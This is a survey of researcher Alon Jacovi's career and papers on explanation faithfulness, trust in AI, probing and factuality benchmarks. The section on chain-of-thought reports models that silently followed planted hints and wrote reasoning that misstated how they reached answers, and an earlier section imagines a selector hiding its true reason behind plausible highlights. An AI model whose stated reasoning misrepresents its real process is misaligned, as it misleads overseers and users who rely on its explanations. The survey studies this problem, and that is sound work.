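# Alon Jacovi: career and research from IBM and Bar-Ilan University to Google

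## Career from IBM Research to Google

Alon Jacovi is a researcher at Google who works on natural language processing, which gets computers to read, write and analyse text in human languages. His best-known papers are about when an explanation of an AI model accurately reflects the model, and what it means for a person to trust AI. Lately he has helped build tests of whether AI systems get their facts right.

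A few terms recur throughout his work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, and can therefore write text. A representation is the list of numbers a neural network uses internally to encode its input. Interpretability is the study of how an AI model reaches its outputs and how to explain this to people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

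Most of the dates in Jacovi's career come from the affiliations on his papers. These dates are approximate, because an affiliation shows where an author was when a paper came out but seldom when a position began or ended.

### Teaching networks to call other programs at IBM

Jacovi's earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Estimate and Replace* (Hadash, Kermany and colleagues, April 2018). *Estimate and Replace* describes a way for a neural network to use ordinary software. Jacovi was the last of six authors and listed two affiliations, IBM's Haifa Research Lab and Bar-Ilan University in Ramat-Gan.

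Ordinary software does many things perfectly that neural networks do badly, such as comparing two numbers. To answer "Is 7.5 greater than 8.2?", it makes sense for a network to read the question and a one-line function to compare the numbers. But this combination is hard to train. For each adjustable number in the network, the training procedure calculates how a small change would affect the error in the final answer, then shifts the number slightly to reduce that error. The calculation has to pass through every step between question and answer. A comparison function jumps from false to true with nothing in between, so it has no slope the calculation can use, and the part of the network that reads the question gets no correction.

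The existing ways around this all had drawbacks. A developer could drop the function and train the network to make comparisons itself, which takes a large amount of data. People could label what the function should receive for every question, which is expensive. Or the network could learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which takes many attempts and gives unstable results.

The IBM team trained against a stand-in. Their model has an *argument extractor*, which reads the question and outputs what the function should receive, and an *estimator*, a second network that imitates the function. Training goes like this:

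1. Feed inputs to the real function and record its outputs. These pairs train the estimator, and they need no human labelling, because the function itself supplies the right answers.
2. Connect the extractor to the estimator and train on questions and final answers. The estimator has slopes where the function has none, so the error in the answer flows back through it to the extractor.
3. When training ends, take the estimator out and put the real function in its place.

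The task is to learn y = f(g(x)), where x is the question, g extracts the arguments, f is the external function and y is the answer. The data contain only x and y, not the arguments g(x).

Suppose the extractor, early in training, picks out 7.5 and 8.2 but chooses "less than". The estimator outputs true, but the correct answer is false. Because the estimator responds smoothly to its inputs, the training procedure can compute that a shift from "less than" towards "greater than" would have moved the output towards false, and it adjusts the extractor accordingly. After training on enough questions, the extractor outputs 7.5, 8.2 and "greater than". The real function can then replace the estimator, and it will give the correct answer for any two numbers.

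With only 250 training questions of this kind, the combined system answered 96.6% of new questions correctly. A network of the same design that learned from the answers alone reached 53.3%, barely better than chance. With 10,000 questions, the scores were 100% and 98%, so the main benefit is that the combined system needs less training data.

A harder test used tables of 25 rows and five columns, with questions such as "Which countries won more than 7 gold medals?" Hadash and colleagues filled the training tables with numbers from 1 to 100 and the test tables with numbers from 300 to 400. A network that had merely picked up how small numbers behave would fail. They compared several ways of training the estimator, with these accuracies:

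| How the estimator learned | Training questions | Test questions, estimator in place | Test questions, real function in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate training | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| In advance, then frozen | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| In advance, then free to change | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Alongside the extractor | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| In advance, then alongside the extractor | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

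With a frozen estimator, the rest of the network could not learn even the training questions. When the estimator was free to change, the network learned them, but the estimator drifted away from the function it was supposed to imitate, and replacing it with the real function at the end failed. Checking the estimator against the real function throughout training fixed this. The last row shows the results on numbers outside the range seen in training. The model was wrong more than half the time with the estimator but got 98% with the real function, because the extractor had learned to pass on the right inputs even where the estimator could not handle them.

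A fuller version followed at ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, with Jacovi now one of four joint first authors. *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces* (Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues, 2019) added tasks with images of handwritten digits. In one, the network was given ten digits and had to output their sum. It never received a label for any single digit, but its extractor learned to read 98.6% of them correctly. On sequences of a hundred digits, its answer was off by 3.3 on average, against 7.88 for a network with special arithmetic units and no outside function. The team also added a penalty for over-confidence, because the estimator's slopes flattened as it grew more confident, which limited how much the extractor could learn through it.

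These tasks are small and artificial. The comparison questions came from ten templates, and the method handled only one call to an outside function. Many real problems need several calls in a row, which both papers left to future work.

In a short passage of the ICLR paper, Jacovi and colleagues also argued that a network of this kind is easier to interpret, because anyone can read what it passes to the outside function. They said the words it looks up in WordNet, a database of synonyms and antonyms, for example, give some insight into how it reached its decision. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the words a model looks up may not be the ones that determine its answer. Much of Jacovi's work from 2020 onwards concerns this difference between an explanation that looks reasonable and one that is accurate.

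In 2020 he published a workshop paper on chatbots with Ofer Lavi, a co-author of both earlier papers, and five others. When a deployed chatbot fails, a human agent takes over, and the operator often keeps a record of the conversation. On his website, Jacovi describes the paper's proposal as a way to turn these records, which cost nothing extra to collect, into automatic recommendations to the developer.

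The April 2018 and January 2019 papers list IBM as Jacovi's affiliation. Neither gives his job title there or the date he left.

### Doctoral research at Bar-Ilan

Both of those papers also list him at Bar-Ilan, so the two affiliations overlapped by at least about nine months. It is unclear whether he was already a doctoral student in 2018. An undated profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him as a PhD student, and Bar-Ilan remained among his affiliations into 2024. Neither the profile nor these papers give the dates of his doctorate or the title of his thesis.

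Jacovi did his doctoral research with Yoav Goldberg. Goldberg completed his own doctorate at Ben-Gurion University in 2011, on the automatic analysis of Hebrew syntax, and worked at Google Research in New York before joining Bar-Ilan as a senior lecturer in February 2013, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017). He is now a professor there and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to his home page. His profile on the research portal of IUCC, a computing body that Israeli universities share, lists the "building blocks" of language as his central interest: syntax, meaning, and which words refer to the same thing. The profile doesn't list interpretability, but his work with Jacovi dealt with it from the start. Their first joint paper, with Oren Sar Shalom in September 2018, examined what the parts of a text-classifying network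 learn to detect. In 2020 the two published their argument about faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning the model used.

Yanai Elazar and Shauli Ravfogel were also at Bar-Ilan, and in 2021 both, like Goldberg, had a second affiliation at the Allen Institute. The three wrote a paper with Jacovi on amnesic probing, a method that deletes information from a representation to test whether the model was using it. According to Bar-Ilan University, Elazar completed his doctorate in its language-processing lab, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and has returned as an assistant professor. Ana Marasović and Tim Miller wrote the 2021 paper defining trust in AI with Jacovi and Goldberg. Jacovi's papers also draw on Miller's own work, particularly for the point that people usually explain an event by contrasting it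 with something that might have happened instead.

Two papers from these years came out of research stays elsewhere. Most of the work on *Scalable Evaluation and Improvement of Document Set Expansion via Neural Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019), by Jacovi, Gang Niu and colleagues, took place during an internship at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, according to a footnote in the paper. Niu worked at RIKEN, as did Masashi Sugiyama, who also had a post at the University of Tokyo.

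The problem they took on is that of a reader who has twenty papers on a narrow medical topic and wants the rest. A search engine can fetch thousands of candidates, and a neural network could then sort them, except that a network normally needs examples of both relevant and irrelevant papers. The reader has only relevant ones and an unsorted heap. Earlier researchers had found a way out by arithmetic. If π is the share of relevant papers in the heap, then

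(1 − π) × (average error on irrelevant papers) = (average error on the whole heap) − π × (average error on relevant papers),

where every error treats the paper as irrelevant. Everything on the right can be estimated without a single labelled irrelevant paper, provided that π is known.

The standard method failed on realistic data. With the true value of π, the network rejected every relevant paper, yet it was still right about 84% of the time because most candidates were irrelevant. Jacovi and colleagues instead set π to one half, regardless of its true value. Accuracy fell to 62%, but the F1 score, which rewards finding relevant papers without too many false alarms, rose from 0 to 33 out of 100. This was a modest gain over the search engine alone, which scored about 27. The team tested the method on topics they had assembled from the subject tags of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers,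 and not with real readers.

Jacovi's other stay was an internship at the Allen Institute, recorded in a footnote to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). The paper is about explaining why a model chose one answer rather than another. Co-authors Swabha Swayamdipta and Yejin Choi were both at the institute, and Choi was also at the University of Washington. Neither footnote dates the internship.

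### Google

Before he worked at Google, Jacovi wrote *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) with Goldberg and three researchers listed in the paper at Google, Jasmijn Bastings, Sebastian Gehrmann and Katja Filippova. They drew on psychology to study what people take away from an explanation. The paper probably did not come from an internship, since it gives Jacovi's affiliation as Bar-Ilan, acknowledges a European Research Council grant, and has no internship footnote like those he put on three other papers.

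In May 2023, Jacovi still listed Bar-Ilan as his only affiliation on *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), by Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, which urges researchers to keep test questions out of the data used to train language models. That October, according to the third internship footnote in his papers, he was an intern at Google Research when he worked on *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023), by Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues. The subject was close to the one he had worked on at IBM. Language models could now learn to call a search engine or a calculator from a handful of worked examples, but the study found that the models of the time mostly did about as well without these tools.

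By the spring of 2024, Jacovi was listing Google Research ahead of Bar-Ilan and using a google.com address. Both details appear in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), which presented a benchmark for programs that check a model's step-by-step reasoning. Later that year, *TACT* (Caciularu, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of calculations over facts scattered through a text, listed him at Google Research only. He therefore seems to have moved from intern to staff between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, and may well have finished his doctorate around the same time. He kept up his connection with Bar-Ilan, and in 2024 he edited the proceedings of the first Workshop on Data Contamination with a group that included Elazar and Goldberg.

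His next large project was FACTS, a family of benchmarks of factual accuracy. He is listed first of 26 authors on *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2025) and second on its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., December 2025). The names at the start of both author lists are in alphabetical order by first name, so his position is not evidence that he led either project.

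Jacovi's undated Underline profile lists him as a research scientist at Google but still describes him as a PhD student. FACTS has authors from Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud and Kaggle, a data-science competition site. It is unclear whether Jacovi is still at Google Research.

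## Conceptual papers on faithful explanation and trust

Between 2020 and 2022, Jacovi wrote four papers that consist mostly of argument. They discuss what makes an explanation of an AI model accurate, how people interpret such explanations, and when people should trust a model.

### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning (faithfulness) and how convincing people find it (plausibility). Researchers had often conflated the two. For example, a developer might add a second network that writes a sentence explaining each decision, and train it on explanations that people wrote. Its sentences will sound like good reasons because it learned from human explanations, but nothing in that training makes them reflect how the first network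 decided.

This matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

Most of their guidelines for testing faithfulness follow from this. Researchers should state which property they are testing. They should not treat people's approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Comparing the explanation with a human-written one is no better, because the person describes how a model ought to reason, and a model that gets the answer wrong may have reasoned differently. Models that their designers call "inherently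 interpretable" need the same tests as other models.

They also reject judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether people do better work with it than without it. A system could highlight random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. This contrived example shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

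Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasoning to check an explanation against it, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, without necessarily endorsing them. Counterexamples to each assumption are easy to think of.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs is unfaithful. But two programs can sort every list into the same order by different procedures, and accurate explanations of them ought to differ.
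- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers therefore change an input slightly and check that the explanation hardly changes. But a lending model might refuse everyone under 21 and look at debts only for the rest. It would refuse two heavily indebted applicants aged 20 and 21, one for age and the other for debt.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers rely on this when they delete the words an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. But in "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not", so no single score for "bad" is right.

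Researchers had mostly used such tests to show that a method is *not* faithful, by finding a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to succeed nearly every time, and so to teach little, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and will differ from it somewhere. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

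This argument proves a little less than they want, because an explanation can leave something out without being wrong. "The model relied on the word *terrible*" can be true even if the model also relied on much else. So the argument rules out complete explanations, but not partial ones that are accurate about what they include. The case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree still holds, because anyone judging a method would still need to know how often it goes wrong and in what kinds of cases.

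Jacovi and Goldberg left the measure itself to others, and researchers still haven't agreed on one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three use the model's confidence in its answer:

sufficiency = (confidence on the full text) − (confidence on the marked words alone)

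comprehensiveness = (confidence on the full text) − (confidence on the text without the marked words)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough to make the model confident that the review is positive. An explanation that marks only "superb" has an ideal sufficiency of 0, because the model is just as confident when it sees only that word. But the explanation fails on comprehensiveness, which is also 0, because deleting "superb" doesn't change the model's confidence.

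Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that people must justify them for each use. Their example is the notice of the principal reasons that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The notice's purpose justifies some choices in a procedure a bank proposed, but leaves others unsettled.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines faithfulness in a way that comes closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. An explanation counts as faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input or the model's internal state, and within a stated tolerance. The changes must also be of a kind the model was trained on, which rules out judging a model by how it responds to garbled text.

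### What people take a highlight to mean

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how even an accurate explanation can mislead, using a type of two-part model. A selector highlights some words of a text, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers accepted these highlights as faithful because no other word could reach the predictor.

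An invented film review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". In this model, a selector chooses the words to highlight and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Suppose the selector had learned from its training data to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive. Suppose it had also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It would then choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which the predictor would reliably classify as negative. The explanation is faithful in the accepted sense, because the predictor saw only "disappointed", but it hides the reason for the decision and makes the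 error look innocent.

A selector could also signal its decision through the positions of the words it highlights, for instance near the start of a text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a model's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. The result could have another cause, such as reviewers tending to put their praise first and their complaints last.

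Jacovi and Goldberg explain the problem using social psychology. People attribute both a cause and a purpose to someone's actions, and they do the same with machines. Someone who sees highlighted text will assume either that the model selected it as a summary before making its decision, or that it selected it afterwards as evidence for that decision. The two-part model does not guarantee that either assumption is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose *aligned faithfulness*, which requires the explanation to be causally accurate and the model to behave as the explanation leads people to expect.

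They propose to change the order of events:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and decides.
2. The selector highlights some words.
3. The predictor reads only those words, and the highlight stands only if the decision is the same.

The highlight is now what it appears to be, evidence for a decision already made. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the predictor reads the full text, so accuracy doesn't suffer. Models that used the old order usually made more errors than comparable models that read the full text, in one case three times as many.

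But the remedy wouldn't expose the problem in the Iran review. The predictor could process the whole text, classify it as negative because of "Iran", and then classify "disappointed" alone as negative too. The highlight would pass the check, but the reader still wouldn't learn that "Iran" had affected the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not cover all the evidence the predictor used. So the remedy makes a weaker claim true, and it helps only readers who know the claim is weaker.

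They also let users ask more pointed questions. A user picks the answer they expected, and the method finds the smallest set of extra words that makes the model choose a different one. For example, a model wrongly classed a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. It classed the story correctly without the headline, but adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to bring back the mistake.

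*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) refines the idea of aligned faithfulness by separating evidence from its interpretation. A list of scores has no meaning until someone interprets it, so only the interpretation can match or contradict people's expectations.

### Explanations as stories about behaviour

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation by the understanding of the model it gives the reader. The explanation succeeds if the model's further behaviour doesn't contradict that understanding, a property they call *coherence*. They argue that faithfulness helps achieve coherence but is not strictly necessary, just as people accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct.

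To say what a good explanation should contain, they turned to research on the everyday ideas, or *folk concepts*, that people use to make sense of behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drove at 50, and an unseen bump then threw it off the road. A full explanation has four parts:

- what the car took to be the case (the limit is 50);
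- what caused it to do so (the sign, the camera and the dirt);
- causes that had nothing to do with how it saw the world (the bump);
- a contrast, meaning what would have happened otherwise (with a clean camera, it would have read the sign correctly).

When part of an explanation is missing, people guess it. A method that highlights "Mexican" in "Best Mexican I've ever had!" shows which word influenced the model's decision, but not how the model interpreted it. One reader may think the model responds to nationalities and another that it responds to types of food, so they will expect it to behave differently on the next review. Other methods show that a model detected a concept, such as whiskers in a picture of a cat, but not what led to the detection. The model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues found that every type of method they examined lacked at least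 one part. They recommend fuller explanations, and tools that let people question a model until they no longer find errors in their understanding of it.

This is compatible with the 2020 rule that people's judgement is no test of faithfulness, because that rule concerned people's opinion of an explanation, while coherence depends on whether the model goes on to do what they expect. The harder problem is that the judge's picture of the model may fit every case she has seen and still fail on the next defendant. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the search for contradictions has to stop somewhere, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide where. Coherence also can't distinguish a true account of a model from a false one that makes the same predictions. That may not matter for everyday use, but it does matter to a defendant who wants to know the actual grounds for a decision.

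### When trust is warranted

Researchers often justify work on explanations by saying it will make people trust AI. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg argue that trust is worth having only under certain conditions.

A dermatologist might use a model to help decide whether photographs of skin lesions show cancer. To trust it, she must be vulnerable, meaning that she thinks the model could be wrong and that an error would be bad, and she accepts the risk. If she has already made up her mind and will ignore the model, her decision doesn't involve trust. She must also trust the model to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a *contract*, such as missing no more than one melanoma in fifty. She could trust it to do that without trusting it to keep her patients' photographs private. The model is *trustworthy* with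 respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, whatever she believes.

Her trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest a test:

1. Measure how much she trusts the model.
2. Make the model worse, or better.
3. Measure her trust again.

Suppose the model now misses one melanoma in five. If her trust falls, at least some of it was warranted. If it stays the same, it came from something other than the model's performance, such as a well-designed screen. Her trust did no harm if the original model was excellent, but she would have trusted a bad one just as much.

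Warranted trust can be *intrinsic*, where the user sees how the model reasons and it matches her idea of good reasoning, or *extrinsic*, where her trust comes from the model's results, such as on a test or in past use. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. A high score on photographs of pale skin is weak evidence that the model will work for patients with dark skin. Intrinsic trust depends on faithfulness. If an explanation has nothing to do with the model's reasoning, it could keep convincing her after the model got worse, and her trust would then be unwarranted.

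Jacovi and colleagues drew useful contracts from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover matters such as privacy, accuracy and fairness. They matched the guidelines to existing methods of explanation and analysis, but listed no methods for several of them, including auditability and redress for people a system has harmed. They also criticised studies that ask people whether they trust a model when nothing is at stake. They thought only two or three of the datasets in ERASER, a popular benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, combined real risk with enough work that a person would depend on the model.

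Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object that a causal link doesn't show that the *amount* of trust is right. If the model gets much worse, the dermatologist's trust might drop only slightly, so that it responds to trustworthiness but is still far too high. The objection is sound, because the test measures how much trust changes, but the definition doesn't specify how much it should change. Ferrario and Loi therefore also require that she has good grounds for believing the model is trustworthy, and that this belief is why she checks it less.

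Ferrario and Loi's second objection concerns explanations themselves. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than chance, with an explanation that reveals which kinds of case it tends to get right. They count this as a reason to trust its correctness more. Ferrario and Loi reply that the model is no more accurate than before and that only the user has improved. They also take trust to mean relying on something with little or no checking, and reading explanations is a way of checking a model. So they think explanations do little for a doctor's trust in the model but can support a patient's trust in the doctor and model together. If the model predicts cancer but the explanation highlights pixels far from the lesion, the doctor can overrule it. This is persuasive, but it works only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise the doctor may overrule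 a model that relied on the right part of the image.

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, so that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense, or reduce it to reliability, which would make a good hammer trustworthy. The definition of Jacovi and colleagues leans towards reliability. They distinguish trust from mere reliance, but only because people attribute intentions to AI, not because of anything about the AI itself. Purves and colleagues want a trustworthy system to be competent, to respond to the morally important facts of a case, and to come with public evidence of both. A contract could include each of these requirements, but Jacovi and colleagues don't specify which contracts a system must keep to count as trustworthy, which is the question Purves and colleagues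 set out to answer.

Researchers can use definitions to decide what to vary in an experiment and how to interpret the result, but not to determine whether doctors' trust follows the quality of their models. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 studies that measured trust and found that the field was still mostly exploratory, with few theories fitted to particular settings.

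### The written reasoning of language models

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations has since spread well beyond highlighted words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, applies it to medical predictions. The distinction is now most prominent in the debate over *chain-of-thought*, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer. These steps read like an account of how the model reached the answer.

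Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a model's written reasoning steps as an explanation without further checks. In one experiment they cite, researchers slipped an answer into the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% rely on the written steps as a true account of the model's reasoning.

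In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) try to explain how the steps a model writes can help it even if they don't describe what it does. Their co-authors include Goldberg and Shauli Ravfogel, who have both also written with Jacovi. A language model produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and carries nothing forward except the text so far. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word each time. The person would write down whatever helps them continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the thinking.

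They illustrate this with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a program can compute each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but those numbers don't show how it does so. It could also store them as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract 10 whenever it reads them, and anyone who took the stored numbers literally would be wrong.

This shows that written steps *can* be useful without being faithful. Experiments are needed to find out how often they are unfaithful. Levy and colleagues nevertheless say flatly that the text is not a faithful explanation, the kind of yes-or-no verdict that Goldberg and Jacovi advised against in 2020. Barez and colleagues stay closer to that advice because they distinguish the ways written reasoning fails. When a model follows a hint and invents other reasons, they call the text actively misleading. In another case,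 Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a memorised shortcut but described adding digit by digit and carrying. They class hidden shortcuts like this as "lossy, not false" and think people can still use the text if they check it by other means.

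## Experiments on models and on people who read explanations

Jacovi has also studied explanations through experiments. Some change a model's internal state to find out what the model relies on, and others ask people what they understand from an explanation. The earlier studies used small models that are long outdated, so their findings about these models are now mostly of historical interest, though their methods have stayed relevant longer.

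### What the filters in a text classifier detect

In 2018, convolutional neural networks were a common tool for sorting texts into categories. Each filter in such a network scores every short run of words in a text, such as every three words in a row, and passes on only its highest score. The network then classifies the text based on those scores. Researchers generally assumed that each filter detected one kind of phrase, and they explained a decision by listing the highest-scoring phrases.

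Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, tested this view on small networks they had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A filter always passes on a score, even if nothing in the review matches it well, so they looked for a minimum score for each filter, below which its output had little to do with the network's classification. Setting all lower scores to zero in the network for film reviews discarded about 44% of the phrases and slightly raised accuracy. The usual explanation therefore listed many phrases the network did not need to classify the reviews.

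One filter could also detect quite different phrases. In the network for business reviews, the same filter responded to "am so grateful" and to "go wrong", which in these reviews usually came from "can't go wrong". Some words lowered a filter's score. The score for a phrase is the sum of the scores for its words, and one filter in the network for electronics reviews gave these results:

- "is surprisingly good": 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 = 9.42
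- "is not good": 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 = 1.70

This filter detects praise partly by the absence of "not", which a list of its highest-scoring phrases would never show.

### Whether a model uses the information it contains

Researchers then turned to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words. Their main tool was *probing*. To find out whether BERT's representations contain parts of speech, a researcher trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell from a word's representation whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. If the probe does well on new words, the representations contain that information, but BERT may not use it. Similarly, handwriting can reveal that someone is left-handed, even though being left-handed had no influence on what they wrote.

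Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted a property from the representations and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words:

1. Train a probe to predict the part of speech. The probe multiplies the numbers in a representation by weights and adds them up, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible representations.
2. Remove whatever lies along that direction, which leaves this probe with nothing to go on.
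3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too. Repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common part of speech.
4. Pass the result to the last part of BERT, which chooses the word, and count how often it is still right.

If h is the representation and w the probe's weights, step 2 replaces h with

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, h′ is (0, 4). A real probe has a weight vector for each part of speech, and each round removes the directions of all these vectors.

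Removing any directions might damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number at random for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, which was high because the text still included the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
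|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows, on phrase boundaries, show that a successful probe doesn't prove that BERT uses the information. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT did no worse when this information was removed. The last part of BERT apparently did not use it, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done so. They also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to conclude much from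 that.

In a harder version of the test, they hid the word that BERT had to predict. Removing information about parts of speech then mostly lowered accuracy on grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

The first row of the table shows the method's main weakness. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-number representations leaves very little information, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more precise way to delete a property, raised this objection. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) then repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their rerun, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech,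 so the original method could not show that BERT used either.

They also tried a gentler method that removes one direction per category, the difference between the average representation of words in that category and the average of all other words. For detailed parts of speech, this meant removing 45 directions instead of 765. BERT's accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 94% after random removal. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original drop to 12% suggested. Elazar and colleagues had expected better ways of removing information to replace theirs.

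Later work also supported their finding about where BERT uses parts of speech. A probe can detect basic parts of speech at every layer, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, and *LEACE* found the effect concentrated there too.

A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and deleted features that ought to matter for this task, but the model's performance didn't change. The model may not have needed those features, or it may have had the same information in a form the method missed, since the method deletes only what a linear probe can find. The same doubt applies to the phrase boundaries.

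### Explaining one answer rather than another

In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues found a way to isolate the part of a model's representation that separates two possible predictions. People who ask why a model made a prediction often have an alternative in mind, and the explanation they need depends on that alternative. If a model classifies a biography as a dentist's, any mention of medicine can explain why it didn't choose accountant, but explaining why it didn't choose surgeon requires something more specific, such as a mention of teeth.

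The last step of a typical classifier is simple. Each profession has a list of weights, its score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the representation h, and the highest score wins. To compare two professions, subtract one list from the other:

u = w(dentist) − w(surgeon)

The model prefers "dentist" when u·h is positive. Anything in h that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the method keeps only the part of h that lies along u:

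C(h) = ((u·h) / (u·u)) u

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, one for medical words and one for words about teeth, and the weights were (2, 3) for dentists, (2, 1) for surgeons and (0, 0) for accountants. When "dentist" is compared with "surgeon", u is (0, 2), so only the words about teeth count. Medical words also count when the comparison is with "accountant", because u is then (2, 3).

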